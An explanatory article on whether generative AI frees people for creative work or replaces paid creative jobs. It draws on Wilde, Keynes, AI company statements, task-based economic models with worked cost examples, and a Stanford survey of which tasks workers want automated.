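# Generative AI, creative freedom and the replacement of paid creative work

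## The promise of creative freedom and how to test it

Generative AI is software, trained on large collections of existing work, that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. It reached the general public in 2022, and businesses soon began using it for work they had paid writers, illustrators, translators and musicians to do. This started an argument about what automation is for, because people had hoped for well over a century that machines would take over dull work and leave humans free to make things, and generative AI could write, draw and compose.

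On 29 March 2024, Joanna Maciejewska, a fantasy and science-fiction author in Virginia, wrote on social media that the biggest problem with the push for AI was "wrong direction". She wanted AI to do her "laundry and dishes" so that she could do art and writing, but she felt she was getting the reverse. A day later she added that she didn't particularly want a laundry robot and had meant "those tasks we hate", such as doing taxes. The original post drew nearly 3 million views on X in under a week, according to Upworthy.

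Maciejewska was saying that AI ought to take over burdensome tasks rather than pleasurable ones, and claiming that companies are automating the pleasurable ones. A reply that Upworthy also printed casts doubt on whether anyone chose this direction, since art and writing turned out to be "significantly easier for AI than washing dishes". That is a decent explanation for laundry but a poor one for tax returns, which consist of text and numbers and need no robot arm. People also disagree about which tasks are burdens. When the joke came up on an open education forum, under a post titled *Tagged for OEG Connect*, one person answered that they liked doing the dishes and found it "a bit meditative".

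### The older hope

Oscar Wilde had the same wish in "The Soul of Man under Socialism" (1891). He thought sweeping a slushy street crossing for eight hours in an east wind was a disgusting occupation, and that "all work of that kind should be done by a machine". Machines would mine coal, stoke steamers, clean streets and run messages on wet days, while people made beautiful things, read them, or just looked at the world. But Wilde also saw that when one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, the five hundred lose their jobs and go hungry while the owner keeps everything the machine produces. "At present machinery competes against man", he wrote. He proposed common ownership of the machines, and did not expect the people who lost their jobs to gain the leisure without it.

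The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a similar future in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Depression. He calculated that capital growing at 2 percent a year would reach about seven and a half times its original size in a century, and he expected living standards in the richer countries to be four to eight times higher by 2030. People would then share the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". He thought the obstacle, "technological unemployment", would be temporary. By this he meant that industry finds ways to save labour faster than it finds new uses for it.

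Keynes worried more about what people would do with the time. He quoted a charwoman's epitaph in which she looks forward to doing nothing for ever while others sing in heaven, and remarked that life would be tolerable only for the singers, "and how few of us can sing!" He too thought free time was worth little without something to do.

Keynes's forecast was plausible at the time. The American full-time working week had already fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and he was roughly extending that trend. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, he did not foresee that hours would stop falling in the 1980s and that the well-off would take most of the productivity gains after that. Wilde's worry about who keeps the proceeds has held up better than the date Keynes predicted.

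### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have offered both parts of the old hope, free time and the chance to make things. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, did so in a talk at Dartmouth College in June 2024. Golec (2024) reported in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* that she said working with AI would let people shed repetitive tasks and give them tools to expand their creative work. NBC Connecticut quoted her as saying that the tools would "lower the barrier for anyone to think of themselves as creative".

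People remember the talk for Murati's remark that some creative jobs might go away, "but maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". Lake (2024), in *AI could kill creative jobs*, noted that she did not name the jobs she had in mind. Most retellings drop the end of the sentence, but TechRadar's *Some creative jobs maybe will go away* includes it, and it shows that she was talking about jobs whose output is not of very high quality. This makes the remark milder, but it also shows how far she was from Maciejewska. Murati was judging a job by its output, while Maciejewska judges it by what it is like to do. A writer of mediocre travel copy may still enjoy the work and need the money.

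OpenAI has been cautious about leisure. In April 2026 it released a 13-page policy paper, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, the paper calls on governments to encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour, four-day week "with no loss in pay". If output and service hold steady, the saved hours would become a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can bank, or both. The proposal does not commit OpenAI to anything, and the web page that introduces the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

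By July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded less hopeful. He told a podcast that technology had long promised people leisure, yet the four-hour working week never arrived for society at large, "and I don't expect AI to change that". TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026) reports his reasoning that people always want more, compare themselves with others, and will end up busier than they expected and secretly happy about it. He was talking about a four-hour week, not a four-day one, so he did not strictly contradict the April paper. Keynes partly anticipated this explanation when he separated absolute needs, which people can satisfy, from the need to feel superior to others, which may have no limit. Unlike Altman, he expected absolute needs to matter more.

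OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI video, on 30 September 2025 and promoted it as a creative tool for everyone. The Sora team told reporters that it had built the app for creativity over passive consumption, Axios reported in *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). In his launch post, *Sora 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that creativity "could be about to go through a Cambrian explosion" and that people are "natural-born creators". He admitted some fear of an addictive feed of machine-made junk. He also wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better, and that OpenAI would change the app or close it if they did not.

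OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, about a week short of six months. Sora had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had dropped 45 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and a planned $1 billion investment by Disney fell through with it. The reason OpenAI gave had nothing to do with whether users felt better off. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) spoke of focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the research team would turn to robotics for "real-world, physical tasks". Altman later put it more bluntly, in an interview summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*: Sora wasn't bad, but coding agents mattered more. (Maciejewska might approve of the robots.)

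Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose software turns a typed description into a finished song, has kept to its promise for longer. Its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said in 2025 that he had no interest in just making existing musicians 10 percent faster. He wanted to build for a billion people, "giving everybody the joys of creating music", according to 404 Media's *CEO of AI Music Company Says People Don’t Like Making Music*. In the same interview he infuriated musicians by claiming that most people do not enjoy most of the time they spend making music. He later told the Associated Press that he wished he had used different words and that he plays every day for fun, as reported in WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026).

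The promise has not changed. In *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from May 2026, Shulman said that 90 percent of Suno's users on any given day create something, mostly for fun, much as people cook at home although a restaurant would do it better. In August, Shulman (2026) repeated in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that far more people would get to experience the joy of making music. He also announced limits on downloads to stop users from flooding streaming services with songs. In doing so, he conceded that people can use the same tool to make music privately and to mass-produce it, and that mass production can hurt other musicians.

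### Four tests of creative freedom

"Creative freedom" covers several things in these promises. *Time* means hours free for one's own purposes, *means* is the ability to make and publish things, *livelihood* is getting paid to make them, and *control* is having a say over what one makes and how. Promises of leisure concern time, while Sora and Suno mainly offer means.

An illustrator might live on thirty commissions a year, mostly menus, posters and school brochures, and get only eighteen the year after her clients discover image generators. With the same kind of software, a man who never learned to draw might write a bedtime story for his daughter, generate pictures by describing each scene, and have a printed book by the end of the month.

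His means have grown enormously, but his livelihood hasn't changed, since he never sold pictures. Her livelihood has dropped by 40 percent, though her means haven't shrunk. She can still draw, and she could use the generator too. She may have more free time, but she'll probably spend it looking for clients, which is not the leisure Keynes had in mind. There is no common measure for comparing his gain with her loss. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether this is progress, depending on whether they care more about how many people can make things or whether a person can live by making them.

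Control is the hardest of the four to judge. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that when a user asks Suno for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip, language models write the lyrics and expand the style into more detailed cues, which Suno's own model turns into sound. The user has picked a subject and a genre, but can also keep revising or write the lyrics themselves, so the degree of control depends a great deal on how much effort they put in. A researcher quoted in *Tagged for OEG Connect* says more generally that AI saves time to the extent that the user will "surrender control over the final product". If that is right, even one person using one tool will often have to give up some control to save time.

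Creative control also includes control over the tool and the material used to train it. Sora's users lost access to the app when it stopped working on 26 April 2026, and in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI tells them to export their videos before it deletes them. WBUR reported that users of Udio, a rival of Suno, left in large numbers after a settlement with Universal Music blocked them from downloading their own tracks. Professional musicians object that developers trained the software on their recordings without asking. The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt told WBUR that companies had consumed musicians' work "in order to replace us". If the illustrator's drawings were in the training data, she could say the same, and she has lost some control as well as income.

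One could object that her lost commissions were not lost freedom because commercial work was never free. Few artists aspire to draw menus, and the client chooses the subject, size and colours and asks for revisions. Oscar Wilde similarly wrote that an artist who sets out to supply what other people want becomes "an honest or a dishonest tradesman".

The reply is that the fees from illustrating menus pay for the years of practice that make an illustrator good and for the afternoons she spends drawing her own comic. Shulman made part of this case when he told WBUR that perfect music takes a lot of repetitions, not all of them enjoyable. Wilde could dismiss the fees because he imagined a future without private property, in which nobody needed them.

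The strength of the reply depends on what she does next. Suppose the commissions took thirty hours a week, and she finds a part-time job that pays the same for twenty-five. She gains five hours for the comic but loses the daily practice, a trade she might well accept. If the job takes forty-five hours, she is worse off in nearly every way. The objection is therefore sound about control, since commercial work does offer little of it, but it leaves out how she earns a living, which affects how much time she has for the comic.

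### Terms for measuring the change

Economists who study automation usually look at *tasks*, the units of work within a job. An illustrator's tasks include talking to clients, sketching, drawing the final picture, correcting it and sending invoices. *Exposure* is how far AI could perform or speed up a task or an occupation, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Lake gives a much-repeated figure, which the head of the online-course company Coursera took from the University of Pennsylvania: for 49 percent of workers, at least half the tasks in their jobs may be exposed to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. This does not mean that 49 percent of workers will lose their jobs, or even use the software. A firm will generally hand a task to AI only if that costs less than paying a person.

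*Automation* means that AI does the task, and *augmentation* means that a person does it with AI's help. If the illustrator generates ten rough layouts with AI and then draws the final poster by hand, AI has automated some of her sketching and augmented the job as a whole. *Substitution* describes what the buyer does, as when the café owner uses an AI picture instead of one he would have bought.

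Augmentation, where AI assists workers, can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose ten illustrators share 100 commissions a year equally, and AI lets each of them complete twenty. If customers still want only 100, five illustrators can do all the work. If lower prices bring in 200 commissions, all ten keep working. So knowing that people use AI as an assistant is not enough to predict their pay, which depends on how much more their customers will buy.

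To find out what did happen, researchers need to know what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. A common way round this is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Say a freelance website carries 1,000 writing jobs a month before the release of a chatbot and 700 a month afterwards, a fall of 30 percent. Blaming the chatbot for all of it would be a mistake if the whole economy had slowed. So the researcher looks at home-repair jobs on the same site, which the chatbot presumably cannot do, and finds that they went from 500 to 450, a fall of 10 percent. The estimated effect of the chatbot is the difference between the two changes:

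(−30%) − (−10%) = −20 percentage points

Put another way, writing jobs would have dropped to about 900 anyway, and the chatbot accounts for the other 200.

The estimate is valid only if writing and repair jobs would have changed at the same rate without the chatbot, an assumption researchers call parallel trends. They can check whether the two groups moved together before the chatbot appeared, but not whether they would have kept doing so afterwards without it. If writing was already shrinking 5 points faster than repairs, the estimate should be nearer 15 points than 20. The chatbot may also have reduced repair jobs, for example if people asked it how to fix a tap instead of hiring a plumber. In that case, subtracting the drop in repairs would make the effect on writing look too small.

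## How a firm decides which tasks to automate

Economists use the same model to describe a café owner's decision to generate menu drawings instead of commissioning them and a car maker's decision whether to install a welding robot. The worker's enjoyment of the task plays almost no part in this model.

### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version that now anchors most research on AI and jobs. In their model, making anything takes a series of tasks, and a firm can give each one either to labour or to capital, which includes software. Machines can't do some of the tasks at all, so people keep those. For the rest, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the firm compares unit costs and picks the cheaper input:

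unit cost = cost per hour / acceptable units produced per hour

If a copywriter earns £24 an hour and writes four product descriptions in that time, each one costs £6. A program that costs £3 an hour and writes one description in that time produces it for £3. The firm uses the program, although the writer is four times as fast. To take over a task, AI has to do it to a standard the buyer will accept and at a lower cost, but it doesn't have to be better than a person.

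Acemoglu and Restrepo call the shift of work from people to machines the displacement effect. Lower costs can counter it by making the product cheaper, so the firm sells more and needs more people for the tasks it hasn't automated. New technology also counters it by creating tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. These two effects don't necessarily offset displacement. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed three decades of slower employment growth in the United States to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

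### The cost of a usable draft

The rule fits a welding robot well, because the robot makes nearly the same weld every time. Image generators and chatbots produce drafts that vary a great deal, and somebody has to look at them and throw the bad ones away. The rule therefore needs a term for checking and another for quality:

cost per usable output = (price of a draft + cost of checking it) / share of drafts that are usable + value lost if the result is worse

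A firm that can use one AI draft in ten has to generate and check ten, on average, to get a usable one. The cost of a usable draft is therefore the cost of generating and checking one draft, divided by the share of drafts that are usable. Suppose an illustrator charges £300 for a commission, while a generated picture costs £0.05, checking it costs £1 (two or three minutes of somebody's time), and one in ten is usable. A usable AI picture then costs £1.05 / 0.1 = £10.50, so the firm keeps the illustrator only if her picture is worth at least £289.50 more to it than the generated one.

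Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | Draft | Check | Share usable | Cost per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | £0.05 | £1 | 1 in 10 | £10.50 |
| Free drafts | £0 | £1 | 1 in 10 | £10.00 |
| Better software | £0.05 | £1 | 1 in 2 | £2.10 |
| Expert needed to check | £0.05 | £30 | 1 in 10 | £300.50 |

The firm's decision here depends heavily on the cost of checking and very little on the price of the software. At £30 a check, the firm would do slightly better to hire the illustrator.

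The last term in the formula, the value lost, depends on the client, so the same illustrator can keep work from one client and lose it from another. A café might lose £40 of goodwill from a slightly odd menu, so it generates the picture. A publisher that expects a better cover to sell 500 more copies, at £2 profit each, loses £1,000 by taking the cheaper one. Some buyers also pay for the fact that a person made the thing. *The task is not the job*, by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, cites an experiment by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel in which the premium people paid for owning something exclusive fell by half when a machine had made it.

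The calculation should also include risk. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a firm assigning each task to a person or an AI agent able to do it, under stated conditions of cost and risk. If one generated picture in 200 resembled a trademarked character closely enough to cost the firm £5,000, this would add an average of £25 to the cost of each picture and bring the total to £35.50. That is more than three times the original £10.50 but still far below £300.

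Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base their theory on the cost of checking. They expect automating a task to keep getting cheaper as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on how fast people can read, look and judge. This explains why the first products to spread were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They also worry that firms under competitive pressure may stop checking work that is cheap to automate but expensive to verify. For example, an online shop with 40,000 product descriptions that cost £1 each to check can save £40,000 by publishing them unread.

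Catalini and colleagues add that people learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, so firms that automate junior tasks reduce the future supply of competent checkers. This is a prediction of their model, and it seems more plausible for a publisher than for a café, whose owner needs only his own taste. An art director who can reject nine covers in ten minutes probably spent years making covers, and the £1 in the formula does not include the cost of those years.

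Checking AI output can also take as much time as the AI saves. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing code and half fixing it. If AI does all the writing, she saves four hours. But people fix their own code faster than somebody else's, and if fixing the AI's code takes her twice as long, she spends all eight hours fixing it and saves nothing. The same arithmetic would apply to an editor who rewrites generated articles.

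### Pictures before laundry

Suppose a household buys a £15,000 robot that lasts three years and saves four hours of chores a week. That is 624 hours in all, at about £24 an hour. Unlike a firm, the household saves no wages, because it pays nobody to do its chores. It is buying free time for more per hour than many people take home from work. If the owner also spends an hour a week supervising and unjamming the robot, the price rises to £32 an hour.

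Part of the problem is that a household has so little work for the robot. A hotel that got forty hours of useful work a week from the same robot would pay £2.40 an hour, and it would save on cleaners' wages. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a home robot could find a large market even at around $20,000 if it folded laundry and cleaned with better than 90 percent reliability. Some households clearly value their evenings at more than £24 an hour. But the café owner saves £289.50 on his first picture without buying any equipment.

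Creative tasks were also easier to automate because their output is a digital file, which software can produce without a robot and deliver anywhere immediately. Developers had an enormous amount of writing and pictures to train models on. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist, told The Robot Report that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train language models, and that nobody has anywhere near as much data for training robots.

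A firm can also use a tool that often makes mistakes if they do little damage and are easy to spot. An image generator can fail nine times in ten and still be worth its price, because the buyer sees each failure immediately and deletes it. A dishwashing robot with the same failure rate would be unacceptable, because it would break nine glasses for every one it cleaned. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that a tool for automation has to be nearly flawless to be useful, and give the example of a robotic surgeon that fails in the middle of a bypass. Their argument holds where mistakes are damaging or hard to spot.

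Finally, firms already bought much of this work as separate tasks from freelancers. A firm can stop commissioning freelancers without the severance pay and formal process that laying off contracted staff can involve. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives this as a reason to expect freelancers to be affected first, and notes that their work usually comes as a well-defined task, such as a logo or a blog post. The firms that had relied on freelancers most spent about three cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending.

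In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec noted that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that the human ability to see and move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so picking up a wet glass feels effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Drawing well seems much harder to most people than folding a shirt, but AI learned to produce passable pictures first.

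Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, disputes that Moravec's paradox is a law of nature. In Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it empirically and argues that it mostly describes which problems AI researchers have thought worth working on. It can't predict which tasks will be easy for AI next. Robots give his view some support, because they have progressed on chores faster than the paradox would suggest. Rivière and Denain reported in February 2026 that laundry folding and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use, with some robots managing in unfamiliar homes. No robot had cooked a complete recipe such as pasta, and robots typically took three to ten times as long as a person. Slowness matters less at home, since a robot can work while the owner is out. The obstacle is variety, because people buy new pans and move the sofa,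 whereas a factory can be arranged around its machines.

Robotics specialists disagree about how soon robots will be able to do physical tasks such as laundry. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that humanoid robots were a few years away, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that September that profitable ones with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years off, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*. Another roboticist, Benjie Holson, told Scientific American that he "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. If Huang and Holson are right, laundry will be automated a few years after illustration, and the order will seem to have depended on which data and hardware happened to be available first.

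### Jobs as linked tasks

The calculation so far treats each task as separate. Research from 2026 drops that assumption, and some of the results are not reassuring for workers.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as an ordered series of steps. A person can do a step by hand or with AI, or the firm can leave it to AI entirely. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. When AI does several consecutive steps, called a chain, a person checks only the last result, so checking a chain of three steps takes no more work than checking a single step.

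Checking AI's work on two steps together can change which steps are worth automating. Suppose a shop needs a picture and a caption, and a check costs £2 whether it covers one item or both. Ignoring the small cost of drafts, AI gets the picture right half the time, so a good picture costs £2 / 0.5 = £4. AI alone gets the caption right four times in five, so a good caption costs £2 / 0.8 = £2.50, while a writer charges £1.50. If each item is checked separately, the shop should therefore keep the writer and pay £5.50 in total. But if AI does both steps and somebody checks them together, both are right 40 percent of the time, and the pair costs £2 / 0.4 = £5. The writer loses the work even though she charges less than AI's caption would cost on its own.

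To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use AI with two descriptions of workflows. Practitioners had put the steps in order in one, and a language model worked out the order in the other, an American database of occupations. In both, the steps that AI performed were next to each other more often than chance would produce. This is weak evidence by itself, because neighbouring steps tend to be similar and AI may simply be good at both. But when similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the step where it also did the neighbouring ones, which is stronger evidence. And among workflows with the same share of steps exposed to AI, AI did fewer of the exposed steps when they were scattered. The share of a job's tasks that are exposed to AI is therefore not enough to predict how many a firm will automate.

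Links between tasks can also protect a job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If an illustrator scores 90 percent on understanding the brief and 80 percent on drawing, the result is worth 72 percent of a perfect one. Imas illustrates the same effect in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* with a drummer whom no band would want because he is only mostly on the beat. When software takes over the illustrator's invoices, she can spend the time she saves on understanding briefs, which makes her drawing more valuable.

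How far AI helps a firm depends on whether the firm can cheaply separate the task AI does from the rest of the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) calls a job a weak bundle if its tasks can be separated this way. Garicano's example in Silicon Continent is travel agents. Booking flights was easy to split off, and employment at American agencies is now more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents moved into planning expensive trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. A job is a strong bundle if customers' needs are unpredictable, doing one task makes a person better at another, or somebody has to be responsible for the whole result. A spot illustration commissioned and delivered by email looks like a weak bundle, while working with an author for a month to decide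 what a character looks like is a strong one.

### What enjoyment is worth to the firm

*Pay and Beyond* (2025) summarises the theory of compensating differentials, in which a job is a bundle of pay and other features, and better features, such as enjoyable work, can make up for lower pay. Suppose the illustrator draws a menu for £300 because she enjoys it, and would want £360 for something equally long and dull. Her enjoyment gives the client a £60 discount. It affects the client's decision only by lowering the extra value her picture must offer over the AI's from £349.50 to £289.50. A discount like that can save the job when AI costs slightly less than a person, but is unlikely to when AI costs £10.50.

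When workers like their tasks, a firm can benefit by giving them more work instead of paying them less. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), each worker will put up with only so much unpleasantness before burning out or leaving, so those who like their tasks will accept more of them for the same wage.

Workers value losing a task they dislike, but only modestly. A supermarket chain moved the job of collecting payment from cashiers to self-service machines, leaving the cashiers to scan. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers* reports that cashiers valued the new job at between 1.5 and 7.3 percent of their wages, and that their heart rates fell by 3.5 percent. On a salary of £24,000, that is between £360 and £1,752 a year, which is the most the chain could hope to save through lower pay. Replacing a cashier saves the full £24,000.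 A firm looking for savings therefore has much less reason to automate tasks that workers dislike than tasks that cost a lot.

Workers' enjoyment of a task might even give a firm a reason to automate it. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) identifies two such reasons. One, which Gans calls containment, arises when workers put unpaid time into the parts of a job they like. An hourly contract can set a minimum time for each task, but it can't stop a designer from polishing a logo all evening. If the firm would prefer her to spend that effort elsewhere, it gains something by automating the logo. In Gans's model, the problem disappears when the firm pays a salary for a well-specified bundle of tasks, so it probably matters more for hourly staff than for most agencies.

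Gans's other argument, in *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), assumes that people value both making something useful and the difference their own work makes. That difference shrinks as soon as a machine could do the job, even if nobody uses the machine. Suppose the illustrator would have drawn the menu for £300 but now wants £340 because the work means less to her. A client for whom the AI option costs £320, including the lost quality, would have hired her at the old price but won't at the new one.

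When a firm automates a task that a worker enjoys, the worker loses more than the fee. *What is Work For?* (2026) divides the non-monetary value of a job into the work itself, the community around it and the status it brings, and defines the loss as the gap between those values in work and out of it. That gap would remain even if a government replaced all the lost wages. Suppose an illustrator earns £26,000 and would have needed £31,000 to take a dull office job instead. If she loses her clients and takes the office job at £26,000, her income hasn't changed, but by her own valuation she is £5,000 a year worse off. Her old clients don't bear that loss, so they don't consider it when deciding what to automate, and wage statistics don't record it.

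### When demand growth rescues the work

The ten illustrators who each doubled their output all kept working only if customers wanted twice as many commissions. The same arithmetic works for any saving in hours. If a design project used to take 10 human hours and now takes 4, clients must order 2.5 times as many projects to provide as much work as before:

required growth in projects = old hours per project / new hours per project = 10 / 4 = 2.5

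In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when this would hold. If AI did 90 percent of the work on each project, keeping everyone employed at their old hours would take ten times as many projects.

Whether buyers respond that strongly depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in purchases for each 1 percent cut in price. If labour were the only cost, the price of a project would fall by 60 percent along with the hours, and demand would need an elasticity of 1, which means clients spend the same total as before. Labour is rarely the only cost, though. Suppose a £600 project consists of £300 for the designer's hours and £300 for printing. After AI the hours cost £120 but the printing still costs £300, so the price falls by only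 30 percent, to £420. Keeping the designer's total hours unchanged still takes 2.5 times as many projects, which now requires an elasticity of about 2.6.

Better quality can also raise demand, which Gans considers a real possibility for lawyers and radiologists who spend the freed time on harder cases. The outcome also depends on demand in Garicano and colleagues' model, where work in weak bundles is lost once demand responds too little to price.

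Even when total hours recover, the work may change and the pay may fall. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how the effects depend on which part of a job is automated. If AI automates the routine part, the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people qualify, and wages can rise while employment falls. If it automates the expert part, more people can do what remains, and employment can rise while wages fall. An illustrator who keeps her four hours but now spends them correcting AI-generated hands instead of drawing is an example of the second case.

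### Who chooses the direction

Acemoglu and colleagues think it is a mistake to take the available technology as given, as the analysis so far does. Technologies can automate tasks or create new ones for people, and they think only those that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. They expect AI to automate many creative tasks, including illustration, animation and writing, and they think firms and developers are choosing this over alternatives that would benefit society. At the launch of their paper, reported by The Hamilton Project, Acemoglu said of creating new tasks that "this is not the direction that AI is going".

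Acemoglu and colleagues argue that bargaining power helps explain which tasks firms automate. Workers whose skills a firm can't do without earn more than they could elsewhere, and managers can take back part of that premium by automating their tasks. Firms may do this even when it lowers total output, so long as shareholders end up with more. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target such well-paid tasks. Developers build what firms will buy. Their existing products and customers also push them towards automation, and much of the field regards machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest goal.

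Others see less choice in which tasks get automated. Susskind, in *what will remain for people to do*, expects machines to take over human tasks gradually and unpredictably but relentlessly, a process he calls task encroachment. AEI's *the mirage of pro worker ai via public policy* (2026) argues that the effects of technology come from millions of business decisions that no planner could steer neatly. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects to defining a good technology as one that makes expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so by that standard teaching everyone to read would be suspect because it was bad for scribes. He thinks economists can rarely predict what a technology will do to workers, and should first show that the market is failing to price something.

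Acemoglu and colleagues concede that worker-friendly tools may be infeasible or less profitable, but doubt that this is the whole explanation. It nearly is for the café owner. He has no staff illustrator whose bargaining power he could weaken and no interest in superhuman machines, and spending £10.50 instead of £300 is reason enough. Their complaint that creators get nothing for the work used in training is fair, but paying creators might not change his mind. Even if it raised the price of a draft twentyfold to £1, his picture would cost £20. The bargaining argument fits a unionised animation studio better than a market of competing freelancers, whose pay includes little premium for a firm to take back.

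Developers' choices need a separate explanation, because someone first had to decide to spend money on image generators. Cost and available data explain much of that decision, as they do for robots. But they don't account for tax returns, and Narayanan's point about what researchers find worth working on also applies. Gans has since described the kind of market failure he asked for. In *Replaceable but Employed*, a developer sets its price against what people charge after the machine exists. If the illustrator now wants £340 instead of £300 because the work means less to her, the developer can charge up to £40 more. So invention can be profitable even when it leaves society worse off, and developers can have a reason to automate the more meaningful, lower-paid task before the duller one. Nobody has yet measured how large that incentive is.

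## The tasks workers want automated and the tasks AI is used for

Some researchers have asked workers which of their tasks they would like automated, and others have counted what people already use AI for. The findings give some support to Maciejewska's complaint that AI is going in the wrong direction, though less than the best-known figures suggest.

### What workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduces WORKBank, a Stanford University database of how workers feel about automating the tasks in their own jobs. The team took the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept only those done on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025 they recruited 1,678 participants through LinkedIn, the freelance marketplace Upwork and the paid-research site Prolific. After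 they dropped occupations with fewer than ten participants, 1,500 workers, 844 tasks and 104 occupations remained.

Each participant first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. Before rating a task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their job. Then they imagined an AI system that could do the task completely and rated how much they wanted it to, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely").

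Workers gave 46.1 percent of tasks an average rating above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude to automation. In arts, design and media the figure was only 17.1 percent. People in that sector said in interviews that AI could make their workflow less tedious or help them manage projects, but they didn't want it to make the work itself ("No content creation", one said).

The scale has no point that means "against", so the results don't show that artists rejected AI for the other 83 percent of their tasks. A task that averages 3.1 counts as favourable, but one that averages 2.9 still has workers who would welcome a fair amount of automation. Most tasks sat near the middle, with only 7 percent averaging 4 or more and 6 percent averaging 2 or less. Tasks also had an average of at most about eight ratings each, so one or two different participants could have moved many of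 them across the line. Still, the gap between the arts and everyone else is wide, and the interviews support the same conclusion.

Participants who rated a task 3 or higher also gave their reasons. The most common, in 69 percent of cases, was to free up time for high-value work. Nearly half mentioned that the task was repetitive, and about a quarter that it was stressful. Most of these people were hoping for better work, which is different from the shorter hours Keynes had in mind.

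Shao and colleagues then ranked the tasks by how much workers wanted to automate them and compared this ranking with rankings by enjoyment and by worry about losing the job. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, −1 that one reverses the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.28 with enjoyment and −0.22 with worry about losing the job. Workers tended to be less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the relationship was weak. Squaring −0.28 gives about 0.08, so enjoyment accounts for roughly 8 percent of the variation in the ranking. Even this may overstate the link, because participants had to think about enjoyment just before they gave their rating.

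Workers' wishes matched what AI can do even less closely. Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners how well current systems could perform each task, and the correlation between their ratings and workers' desire to have the tasks automated was 0.17. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, which would lower any correlation, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. A low correlation is hardly surprising, though, since the effort needed to check a task's output and the training data available for it depend little on whether people like the task.

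To find out what start-ups were working on, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match companies backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products might perform. Of these matches, 41 percent were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate. The average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between wanted and unwanted tasks, so founders seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than deliberately gone against them. Most of the matches were in software development and business analysis, which fits Acemoglu and colleagues' point that developers build what firms will buy.

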